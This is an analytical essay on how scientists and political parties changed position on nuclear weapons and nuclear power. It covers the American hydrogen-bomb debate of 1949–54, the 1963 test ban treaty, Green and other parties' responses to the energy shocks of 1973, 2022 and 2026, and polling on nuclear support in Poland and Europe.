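Harold Urey, who won the Nobel Prize for discovering heavy hydrogen, was one of the movement's best-known speakers after the war. Time reported his reaction to the Soviet test: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." By October he was warning that the Soviets could overtake the United States in about two years. He blamed the slow American program on a mistaken wish to guard "the Secret", according to a newspaper report from that month, *Soviet May Catch U.S. In Bomb Race In Two Years*.

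According to Time, Urey said in late January 1950 that he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build the hydrogen bomb, but that losing the arms race on purpose would mean losing its liberties. He then went quiet, telling an associate that he didn't want people to call him the father of the hydrogen bomb. He still supported building it, and in 1952 he urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer, whom he accused of obstructing the work. Urey does not seem to have opposed the hydrogen bomb before 1949, so his support for it was probably a change of priorities, not a reversal.

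Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, is a clearer case. After the Soviet test he seriously considered joining Teller's project. He decided against it after long discussions with his friends Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek about what the world would be like after a war with hydrogen bombs.

Two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean of the AEC that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our National security", and that he could not in good conscience work on it (quoted in Wellerstein 2012, *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*). He told the director of Los Alamos the same thing that day, but added that his decision might change if war broke out. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Bethe began work on the bomb that summer.

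In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that his main motive had been the hope of proving the bomb impossible. He was speaking in 1954, four years later, and had good reason to want his conduct to look consistent, but his account is still believable because the 1950 design really was failing. His letter from February 1950 is good evidence that the war mattered, since he named war as a condition before it happened.

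### Fear of the Soviets and the design of 1951

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb did not change their minds in late 1950, when Chinese troops were routing American-led forces in Korea, which suggests that fear of the Soviets was not enough to persuade them. That autumn the General Advisory Committee complained that work on the hydrogen bomb was interfering with work on atomic bombs. A panel under Oppenheimer used the Korean War to argue for more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, and estimated that the hydrogen bomb was at least five years away.

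They had technical reasons. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the hydrogen fuel would not keep burning. The bomb also needed more and more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only if fewer atomic bombs were built. Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, told Congress in November 1950 that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic ones.

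In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a new design for the hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs had used an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel, but this one used the atomic bomb's X-rays to compress the fuel. According to Teller, Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the design by June. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet" and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

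Bethe committed himself at about the same time, but he gave a different reason. He thought that once the bomb was possible, the Soviets could build it too, so the United States should have it first. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of his change of mind quotes him making a similar argument. In 1954 he was asked whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if the design had existed then, and he said he thought he might have.

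Fear of the Soviets and the new bomb design therefore seem to have influenced different people. Fear was enough for Lawrence, Compton, Urey and Truman, who backed the hydrogen bomb when nobody had a workable design. The new design mattered more to the opponents, though partly because it made a Soviet hydrogen bomb much more likely. Galison and Bernstein give evidence of these positions for some of the leading figures.

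| Scientist | September 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 | After the 1951 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it, but tried to stop the first test |
| Fermi | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets also held back | Had worked on it since 1950 |
| Bethe | Not openly opposed | Not openly opposed | Against | Worked on it |
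| Compton | Against | For by 1948 | For | Asked for a halt to testing in 1954 |
| Lawrence | Against | Little interest | For | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb may have fallen silent without being persuaded. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner who had pressed for the bomb, told the FBI's director that the Fuchs case would make physicists careful about what they said in public. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950, and a chemist who supported the bomb later claimed some of the credit for his defeat. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer tried to prevent the first full test, hoping for an agreement with the Soviets to ban such tests, but found no support in Washington. Conant, leaving the General Advisory Committee that June, described its work in his diary as "a bad business now threatening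 to become really bad".

Bethe accepted the test but disliked its date, 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election. He asked Dean to postpone it because he feared that politicians would convince voters the country was now invincible and could risk a major war. The AEC went ahead on schedule.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, held a hearing the following spring. Oppenheimer tried to argue that in 1949 he had opposed only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the exchange in which the AEC's lawyer read him the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that the sentence opposed the program itself.

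All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But five other supporters testified for him, and Compton sent a letter on his behalf. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better". The AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in June 1954, with one commissioner dissenting. The US government did not formally void that decision until 2022.

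One question at the hearing was whether the opponents had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller thought it would have been built about four years sooner if Oppenheimer had given his moral support in 1945. Bethe had already denied, in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), that work had been slower than was technically feasible. He saw the 1951 design as an inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Neither man was neutral, but the 1950 calculations support Bethe, because more people working on the old design would mostly have found more reasons why it failed.

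The Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 20 months after the Americans tested one that a plane could carry. Lawrence and Strauss were therefore wrong to fear that the Soviets were ahead. But Oppenheimer was probably also wrong when he told Alvarez in 1949 that the Soviets would not build a hydrogen bomb if the Americans held back, because Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948.

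### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

In March 1954, the United States tested the first plane-deliverable hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The test, named Bravo, was nearly twice as powerful as the bomb's designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Protests followed in many countries. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that people saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" and considered halting tests, but he gave way to the military. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

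The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how the talks stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted them because underground tests were hard to detect, while the Soviets thought they were a cover for spying. The talks collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane in May 1960.

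In the summer of 1961, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened war over Berlin, a Gallup poll found that Americans favored nuclear testing by two to one. The Soviets resumed testing that autumn and exploded the largest bomb in history. In September John F. Kennedy, who had supported a test ban since 1956, and the British prime minister proposed a ban that would cover only atmospheric tests and need no inspectors. The Soviets refused, and in April 1962 the Americans resumed testing in the atmosphere.

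That October the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war before Khrushchev withdrew them. In December he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections, but they could not agree on how many. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in a speech partly written by Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned against testing, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which was close to the offer he had turned down in 1961. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty by 25 July.

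Kennedy had wanted a ban all along, so it was Khrushchev who reversed his position. This was a conversion, because he led the Soviet government throughout. It is less clear whether the missile crisis changed his mind. The Nuclear Museum quotes two arms control scholars, Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* instead credits the crisis with creating the urgency that broke the deadlock.

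The timing suggests that the Cuban missile crisis did more than the protests to bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. Protests about fallout had gone on since 1954 without producing a treaty, and Khrushchev had refused similar terms a year before the crisis. But the protests gave both governments a reason to care about atmospheric tests in particular. Other conditions had changed too, since both countries had just completed large series of tests and had less to lose by stopping, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China.

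The Soviet test of 1949 showed Americans that a rival had the atomic bomb, and the obvious response was to get ahead again. In 1962 both sides already had nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had just shown their leaders how easily they might end up using them. This difference may explain why the two events had opposite results.

### The Senate vote and the tests that continued

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September 1963. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) thanked the leaders of both parties. Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a blog post based largely on a congressional almanac, counts only eight Republicans against it. Nine of the 11 Democrats who opposed it came from the South. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, had been skeptical until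 the Joint Chiefs persuaded him. Gallup found the public in favor by 63 percent to 17. The question differed from the one asked in 1961, so the two polls can't show how many people changed their minds.

In return for the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban treaty, Kennedy promised them an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Teller opposed the treaty anyway, because he thought it would give the Soviets an advantage, while the director of Los Alamos supported it. The Senate voted 61 to 33 to set aside a proposal to state that the treaty did not bar the use of nuclear weapons in war.

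The treaty largely ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, but testing continued underground for three more decades. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Kennedy had hoped that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty's success also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, since the public had mostly objected to the fallout. Governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and three years later the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

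## Party decisions on nuclear power in 1973, 2022 and 2026

A cut in oil or gas supplies hits many countries at once, which makes it easier to compare how their parties react. Wars caused large cuts in 1973, when Arab producers withheld oil; in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine; and in 2026, when the war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Parties that opposed nuclear power reacted very differently from one another, and the ones that moved furthest towards it had usually started moving before the war.

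### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbors, Arab producers cut their oil output and refused to sell to countries that backed Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within three months.

France was not a target of the embargo, but it generated much of its electricity from imported oil. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the country would start building 13 large reactors within two years, and nuclear power eventually supplied about 70 percent of French electricity. But the governing Gaullists had wanted reactors for years, so the plan sped up an existing policy.

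Sweden's Centre Party, originally a farmers' party, turned against nuclear power a few months before the 1973 oil embargo. It had supported the reactor program that parliament approved around 1970, but in the spring of 1973 it came out against more reactors. The Social Democratic government then responded to the oil crisis by planning more, and voters who disliked those plans could support a large party that opposed them. The Centre's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against nuclear power. His coalition partners wanted the reactors, and he resigned over the dispute two years later.

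Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, called a referendum for November 1978 on whether to start up Austria's first reactor, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. The conservative People's Party had favored nuclear power when it governed but opposed opening this plant. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. The no side won with 50.5 percent, a margin small enough that party competition may well have decided the result. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks, and Kreisky stayed in office.

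The embargo gave all three governments the same argument for building reactors. It probably also helped their opponents, because more people object when reactors are built faster.

### Finland's Greens

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Green parties that had opposed nuclear power for decades were in government in Finland, Belgium and Germany.

Finland's Greens had twice left a government over plans for a new reactor, in 2002 and 2014. On 21 May 2022 their assembly adopted a program that calls nuclear power sustainable energy, supports longer licences for existing reactors, and asks for a simpler approval process for small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the program passed by a large majority and made them the first Green party to take this position.

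*How Finland's Green Party Chose Nuclear Power*, by Törmänen, a participant, is the most detailed account of how this happened. Törmänen, a biologist and pro-nuclear campaigner, joined the party in 2019. The campaign had begun in 2008, when some members founded a group called Greens for Science and Technology. Other members told them they were in the wrong party, and some suggested that the nuclear industry was paying them. But one of the founders, Osmo Soininvaara, was a former party chair, and another former chair later publicly supported them. In 2014 the party stopped asking for existing plants to close early. By 2022 the group's members sat on the working groups that drafted party policy. They wrote their position into the proposals that more than 400 delegates voted on at the party assembly, though Finnish newspapers mostly covered the assembly's debate on cannabis.

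The change happened partly because some long-standing members had changed their minds and partly because newer members, like Törmänen, had already formed their views before they joined.

The war seems to have played a small part in the decision. In Törmänen's account of the debate, opponents raised cost, accidents, terrorism and waste, and supporters answered mainly with climate change. She describes the war as an extra reason to give up fossil fuels. The war did affect one project, a new plant with Russian backing that the Greens had wanted to scrap. In their new program, the Greens accepted its cancellation but asked for the same amount of steady low-carbon power from another source. Törmänen is a campaigner and has some reason to credit the campaign, but the party made its first concession eight years before the invasion, which supports her account.

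The Finnish Greens will probably keep their support for nuclear power. They went into opposition after the April 2023 election, but by Törmänen's account their youth wing wanted the party to go further, and no party in the Finnish parliament wanted less nuclear power.

### Belgium's Greens

Belgium's two Green parties, the French-speaking Ecolo and the Dutch-speaking Groen, were in the government that passed a law in 2003 to close every reactor by 2025. When they returned to office in 2020, the coalition agreement retained that date but allowed the government to keep two reactors open if the electricity supply was at risk.

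On 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Belgian government decided to run the country's two newest reactors for ten more years. Tinne Van der Straeten, the energy minister who had to carry this out, belonged to the green party Groen. The government still closed another reactor that September, despite protests over energy prices, according to Al Jazeera's *No nuclear power ‘renaissance’ as Europe wrestles energy crisis*.

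The ten-year extension was a long exception to the 2003 law, which stayed in force for the other reactors, and the Greens never said that nuclear power was a good idea. Besides the war, they faced pressure from the French-speaking liberals in the coalition, who had wanted the extension before the invasion, and from the government's existing plan to settle the question that spring. The Greens lost heavily in the June 2024 election and left office. They voted against the repeal of the 2003 law in May 2025, which parliament passed by 102 votes to eight.

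### Germany's Greens

Germany's Greens conceded much less. In March 2022 Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, and his colleague at the environment ministry advised against running the last three reactors past December. One reason was that the reactors would save little gas, since they make electricity and German homes and factories burned most of their gas for heat. By September, pipeline deliveries from Russia had stopped, and Habeck was proposing to keep two of the three reactors as an emergency reserve until the spring.

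The Free Democrats, who were also in the coalition, wanted to buy fuel and run all three reactors for longer. In October a Green party conference accepted the reserve but ruled out new fuel. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, then overruled both parties and ordered all three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, when they closed. The Greens accepted the government's decisions to return coal plants to service and build terminals for imported gas, which suggests that they were more willing to compromise on fossil fuels than on nuclear power.

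The Greens have continued to oppose nuclear power, but with different arguments. In Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option*, Iulia Sava writes that Green politicians now talk more about the economic benefits of leaving nuclear power and less about the environment. She also links the party's distance from public opinion to its fall from about 15 percent of the vote in 2021 to 11.6 percent in 2025. That is possible, but the Greens had also governed through high inflation and a bitter dispute over heating systems, either of which could explain a loss of that size.

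### Why the three Green parties differed

These results match what had happened inside each party before the war, not the size of the shock. Germany depended heavily on Russian gas, while Finland used little gas of any kind, yet Finland's Greens moved furthest and Germany's moved least. Finland's Greens had an organized pro-nuclear group that had been active for 14 years, and Belgium's had already signed an agreement that included an exception. Germany's Greens had neither, and because their party grew out of anti-nuclear protests, dropping its opposition to nuclear power would have meant giving up much of its reason for existing.

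This fits Sabatier's view that a shock helps a group that already exists and is ready to use it. It also resembles the case of Satsuma and Chōshū, where the domain with the deeper commitment needed the larger shock. Governments that favoured nuclear power followed the same pattern, with plans already in place before the invasion. The Dutch coalition proposed two new plants in December 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron announced six new French reactors days before the invasion. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Al Jazeera that the war had reinforced existing trends in countries that already used nuclear power and had slowed the exit of some others.

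### The war on Iran and Taiwan's gas

The 2026 crisis began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran early in the year. Fighting then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. Much of the world's oil passes through the strait, along with all of Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping.

The disruption continued after a ceasefire. In the spring the strait was still partly closed, according to Daily Sabah's *IEA 2026 Review*. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil output and 60 billion cubic meters of gas output, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Nakano's *The Hormuz Energy Crisis Generates a Tailwind for Nuclear Energy* reports that Asian energy prices after February were roughly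 50 to 100 percent higher than before. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that gas in both Asia and Europe became more expensive than at any time since the crisis of 2022–23.

Taiwan was unusually exposed. It made 47.8 percent of its electricity from gas in 2025, and nearly a third of its LNG came from Qatar, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. LNG is hard to store for long, and in March 2026 the island had enough for 12 to 14 days, compared with more than 100 days of oil. The first batch of nuclear fuel that Taipower, the state utility, planned to buy for one plant would last at least a year and a half.

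The closure also resembled a Chinese blockade, which Taiwan had feared for years. A blockade could stop the same tankers, and a ceasefire in the Gulf would not help.

### The Democratic Progressive Party before the war

The DPP began acting on its founding pledge to end nuclear power when it first won the presidency in 2000. President Chen Shui-bian halted work on a fourth nuclear plant, and in 2002 his government wrote the goal of a "nuclear-free homeland" into the Basic Environment Act. The Fukushima accident of 2011 strengthened the policy while the party was in opposition. After Tsai Ing-wen won the presidency in 2016, an amendment to the Electricity Act set 2025 as the deadline for ending nuclear power.

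The party kept this policy even after 59.5 percent of voters in a November 2018 referendum chose to abolish the 2025 deadline. Two months later the economics minister announced that no plant's operating life would be extended, according to World Nuclear News. The reactors continued to close as their 40-year licences expired. The government had planned for renewables to supply 20 percent of electricity by 2025, but they reached only 13.1 percent, and gas filled most of the gap.

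The opposition moved first to bring reactors back. In May 2025 the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, which together hold a majority in the legislature, passed an amendment that allowed plants to run for 60 years. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down days later. In August the two parties put restarting Maanshan to a referendum. About 74 percent of voters said yes, but the proposal failed because turnout was too low for the yes votes to reach the required quarter of the electorate.

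Lai Ching-te had been less strict than Tsai on nuclear power for some time, although he was her premier during the 2018 referendum. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) traces the change to his 2023 presidential campaign, when he indicated that he was open to restarting at least one plant. In late 2025, months before the war, his economics ministry judged that Maanshan and a second plant, Kuosheng, could restart, and Taipower was preparing to apply in March. The KMT's complaints confirm this timetable. Cheng and Shih report in Focus Taiwan that, during the Middle East crisis, the party's spokesperson demanded an emergency order to restart Maanshan and said that a review scheduled for March would come far too late.

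### Lai's announcement and the party's allies

Lai announced the restart plan to business leaders in Taichung on 21 March 2026. According to the Taipei Times, he justified it by citing the amended law, economic growth, demand for low-carbon electricity and the needs of AI. The newspaper did not report the Iran war as one of his reasons. He discussed the Middle East separately, mostly to reassure people about gas reserves. He also said that Taiwan could keep its electricity supply stable until 2032 without nuclear power. The next day he added geopolitical change to his reasons. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) attributed the plan to the Iran war in its headline, but its text gave only the reasons from the speech.

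The appeal to the law was rather weak, since the amendment allowed Taipower to apply but did not require it to. It was politically useful because it made it look as if the opposition had forced the change on the government, and some DPP members described the change that way. TVBS News reported that Premier Cho Jung-tai told a legislator that opposition to nuclear power was not a "spiritual tablet", the kind Taiwanese families keep to honor their ancestors.

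Environmental groups that had campaigned beside the party for decades felt betrayed. One group compared Lai, who claimed to have reached the nuclear-free goal, to a smoker who announces that he has quit after a day without a cigarette, then lights another the next morning. Tsui Shu-hsin of the Green Citizens' Action Alliance said Lai might be able to explain himself to his business friends, but asked how he would answer to his supporters (Focus Taiwan, *Nuclear review can go hand in hand with green energy push*, 2026). On 26 March, anti-nuclear groups protested outside the cabinet building and accused him of breaking his election promises (Liu and Lei, *Taiwan activists protest Lai’s nuclear power restart plan*, 2026).

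Chao, Wei and Yang (2026), three members of the Taiwan Climate Action Network, argued in *Taiwan’s Nuclear Phase-out* that the war showed a danger of nuclear power. They pointed out that Russia had seized a Ukrainian nuclear plant and used it for blackmail, and that the fighting in the Middle East had brought threats against the Bushehr plant in Iran and the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. They wrote that an enemy would not need to hit a reactor in Taiwan, because cutting its cooling or its power lines could be enough. This objection is serious, and it is strongest for a Chinese attack, which worries Taiwan most. It is weaker for a blockade without bombing.

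Lai had some trouble explaining to these groups why he had changed course. According to Chao, he was initially reported as saying at their 21 April meeting that economic growth, AI and slow progress on renewables had put his government under pressure to restart reactors. A day later his office denied that he had made this argument.

### Progress since March 2026

Taipower applied to restart Maanshan that month, and the regulator finished reviewing the plan in September. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) lists the remaining work, including studies of aging parts, radiation and earthquake safety. Maanshan could run again in 2028 at the earliest, and Kuosheng perhaps a year later. Together they could supply about 11 percent of Taiwan's electricity, so they would replace less than a quarter of its gas.

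The DPP has avoided saying it has changed its mind. When the KMT demanded an apology in September, Chuang Jui-hsiung, who runs the DPP's legislative caucus, replied that the nuclear-free policy had reflected public concerns when the party adopted it. He added that it was premature to conclude the government had decided on a restart. Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) also quotes him asking whether two former KMT presidential candidates who had campaigned against nuclear power would apologize too.

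The KMT had put the whole nuclear-free policy to a referendum on 28 November, the same day as the local elections. Three days before the vote, Chuang encouraged people to take part and said the main question was whether Taiwan could solve its nuclear waste problem. He did not tell them which way to vote, according to 金 (2026), in *廢除非核家園公投怎麼投？*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This was a mild position for a party that had campaigned against nuclear power for 40 years.

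The proposal passed by 7.43 million votes to 4.56 million. Comparing this with the failed vote of August 2025 doesn't show that the war changed people's minds, because the yes share fell from about 74 percent to 62 percent. Turnout rose from 29.53 percent to 62.79 percent because a change in the law had let the referendum share a day with the elections, as Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) explains. The fall in the yes share doesn't show that support dropped either, since the people who voted in August 2025 were probably the keenest on a restart.

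The result doesn't restart any reactor or remove the nuclear-free goal from the statutes. The cabinet said it would respect the vote but repeated Lai's conditions of safety, social consensus and a solution for waste, according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). Opponents can use the waste condition to delay a restart for years, since Taiwan has not chosen a site for permanent disposal.

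As in Germany in 2022, fuel purchases may be the best sign of what Taiwan's government intends. People familiar with the plan told the Taipei Times that Taipower must order fuel rods by the end of 2026 to restart Maanshan in 2028. If it places the order, it will be much harder to describe the DPP's new position as only a review.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea also imports its gas by sea, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, also comes from a party that once wanted to leave nuclear power. The Democratic Party pursued a phase-out under President Moon Jae-in, from 2017 to 2022. But Lee, who was elected in 2025, confirmed in January 2026, before the war disrupted any gas supplies, that the country would build two large reactors planned by his conservative predecessor's government.

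In March, after the disruption began, Lee's government announced that it would raise the use of its existing reactors from under 70 percent of capacity to 80 percent and bring six of them back early from maintenance. In June the state nuclear company chose a site for the new reactors. Nakano, an energy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that semiconductors make up more than a fifth of South Korea's exports and that the government expects electricity demand to keep growing. The war changed how South Korea ran its reactors that spring, but it can't have caused the governing party's change of position.

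Japan's government had also changed its policy earlier. Each energy plan after Fukushima had aimed to use as little nuclear power as possible, but the plan of February 2025 dropped that aim and set a target for nuclear power to supply 20 percent of electricity by 2040. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a package of measures to make the energy system more resilient, and Nakano expected it to recommend building more reactors. In July, 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors were running. The Liberal Democrats, who have governed for most of the period since Fukushima, never opposed nuclear power in principle, so their change of policy was smaller than Taiwan's or South Korea's.

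### How much the wars explain

In most of these cases the party had changed its position somewhat before the war, and the size of that change is a fairly good guide to what it did next.

| Party | Shock | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre Party, Sweden | 1973 | Had just turned against nuclear power | Kept its opposition |
| Greens, Finland | 2022 | Had a pro-nuclear group since 2008 and accepted existing plants in 2014 | Endorsed nuclear power |
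| Greens, Belgium | 2022 | Had accepted a possible exception for two reactors | Allowed ten more years for those two |
| Greens, Germany | 2022 | No change | Allowed three and a half months |
| DPP, Taiwan | 2026 | Its president was open to restarts, and a ministry had found them feasible | Applied for a restart |
| Democratic Party, South Korea | 2026 | Its president had confirmed two new reactors | Ran existing reactors harder |

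The pattern among these six parties is close to Saldin's claim that wars speed up changes already under way. But six parties are too few to prove a rule, and a party that reversed without warning might differ from these.

Climate policy explains the most in Finland, where the pro-nuclear Greens based their whole case on it. In Taiwan it mattered mainly because of the European Union's carbon charge, which gives exporters a reason to want clean electricity. Electricity demand explains more in Taiwan and South Korea, which both make chips for the AI boom. Neither pressure arose suddenly, so neither can explain why a government acted when it did.

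Party competition matters more in Taiwan than Lai's speeches suggest. In the summer of 2025, DPP supporters tried to recall 31 KMT legislators and failed to remove any of them, so the opposition still controlled the legislature going into a year with local elections. Polls showed growing support for nuclear power, even among DPP voters. Specialists interviewed for *The political power struggles behind Taiwan's referendum on nuclear power* (Chew, 2026) thought the opposition wanted the November referendum at least partly to increase turnout among its voters. By moving first, Lai had made it harder for the KMT to campaign on the issue. Politicians were already changing sides before the war. Huang Kuo-chang, the leader of the Taiwan People's Party, had opposed the pro-nuclear referendum of 2018 but backed the one in August 2025.

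Another possible cause is pressure from Washington. Chao Chia-wei and colleagues write that American officials had been urging Taiwan to keep nuclear power as protection against a blockade. Chang Chun-hao, a political scientist at Tunghai University, said there was no evidence that such pressure explained Lai's decision. If it did, the cause would still be a security concern, but one about China that predated the Iran war.

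Taipower would probably have applied in March 2026 even without the war. The war may have made the application easier to defend, and it gave the business groups that Liu describes a stronger case when they asked in October for a faster restart. The application can't have been a plan for getting through the crisis, because no reactor could run before 2028.

It is also hard to separate the causes behind the IEA's figures. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 describes the crisis as an echo of the 1970s that will reinforce nuclear power's comeback. Nearly 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity were under construction in mid-2026, the most in more than 35 years, and more than 50 countries had nuclear plans or targets. If governments follow their stated policies, world capacity will grow from 420 gigawatts in 2024 to 592 in 2035 and 886 in 2050. But any reactor under construction by mid-2026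 was almost certainly planned before the war. The agency also attributes much of its upward revision to China and the United States, which produce most of their own energy and where no governing party had to reverse a commitment to close reactors. It expects the world's electricity use to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, which would favor new power plants of most kinds even if the strait had stayed open.

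Solar power is growing much faster than nuclear power. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the IEA expects solar output to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much as in 2025, which was a record year. It expects nuclear output to grow more slowly than it did in 2025, and expensive gas to keep more coal plants running.

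## Surveys and experiments on opinion after a shock

In May 2021, 39 percent of Poles favored building nuclear power plants in their country. By November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, 75 percent did, and opposition had fallen from 45 percent to 13. The Polish polling institute CBOS asked the same question of 1,163 randomly chosen adults in the first survey and 1,038 in the second, and reported the results in *Opinions on the development of nuclear energy*. Chance alone could make samples of that size differ by about four points, so Polish opinion certainly changed. CBOS's *Surge in Public Support for Nuclear Power in Poland* (2022) attributes the rise to the war, which had made fuel scarcer and more expensive. The war probably caused some of the 36-point rise, but not necessarily all of it.

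### Working out the war's share in Poland

The effect of the war is the difference between what Poles thought in November 2022 and what they would have thought if Russia had not invaded. The second can't be measured, so the best substitute is the trend in opinion before the invasion. Half of the 18 months between the two CBOS polls came before the invasion. CBOS did not ask the question in between, but the Polish government commissioned its own polls.

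| Date | CBOS: in favor | Government poll: in favor | Government poll: strongly in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 to March 2018 | 34% | 59% | About 25% |
| 2020 | – | 63% | 31.7% |
| May 2021 | 39% | – | – |
| November 2021 | – | 74% | 43.3% |
| Late 2022 (after the invasion) | 75% | 86% | 56.7% |
| November 2023 | – | 89.9% | 61.7% |
| Late 2025 | – | 91.9% | – |

The 2017 government figure comes from World Nuclear News' *High support for nuclear among Polish citizens*, and the total for 2022 from *Nuclear projects are gaining momentum*. Miedziowe Fakty, a Polish news site, lists the figures for strong supporters from 2020 on. The most useful poll was taken in November 2021, three months before the invasion. According to World Nuclear News' *Polish support for nuclear on a high*, interviewers telephoned 2,148 people, and support had risen by 11 points in a year.

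In the government polls, support rose by 11 points in the year before the war and by 12 points in the year that included the invasion. If support would have kept rising at the earlier rate without the war, the war added one point. Strong support rose by 11.6 points and then by 13.4, so on the same assumption the war added 1.8 points.

That figure is probably too low, because support is harder to raise when most people already agree. The share of Poles not in favor shrank by 30 percent in the first of those years and by 46 percent in the next. The earlier trend might also have stalled without the war.

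The government polls also allow a rough estimate of what CBOS would have found in November 2021. Their figures were higher than those of CBOS by 25 points around the start of 2018 and by 11 points in late 2022. Subtracting those gaps from 74 percent gives a CBOS figure between 49 and 63 percent, which would put 10 to 24 of the 36 points before the invasion and 12 to 26 after it.

Other causes also contributed to the remaining points. CBOS notes that the government had stepped up its reactor program in the months before the November 2022 poll, and had chosen technology from the American company Westinghouse for the first plant. Gas prices were already high across Europe in late 2021. The war therefore explains at most about 70 percent of the rise that CBOS measured, and probably much less.

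The change has lasted, at least in the government's polls. *Poll Shows Over 90% Support For Nuclear Power In Poland* (Kraev, 2026) reports 91.9 percent support in late 2025. Climate concern is unlikely to have sustained this support. CBOS's *Opinia publiczna o polityce energetycznej* (2024) found that the share of Poles who wanted their country to reach net zero emissions by 2050 or earlier fell from 48 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in April 2024.

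### Nuclear power in the rest of Europe

Support for nuclear power also rose in western Europe. Brugidou and Bouillet (2023), in *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion*, compared surveys from 2021 and 2022 and found increases of 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium, with a smaller rise in France, where support was already high. Support rose on both the left and the right, and noticeably among people with no party. Support for gas and coal power also rose, which suggests that many people wanted more energy from almost any source.

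Brugidou and Bouillet attribute these changes to the war but also argue that the rise began before it. Their best evidence is a French survey question about the future of nuclear power, repeated in October 2020, June 2021 and June 2022. Support rose by 15 points between the last two dates, to 53 percent. But energy was also a major issue in France's presidential election in spring 2022, so the survey can't separate the effect of the election from that of the war.

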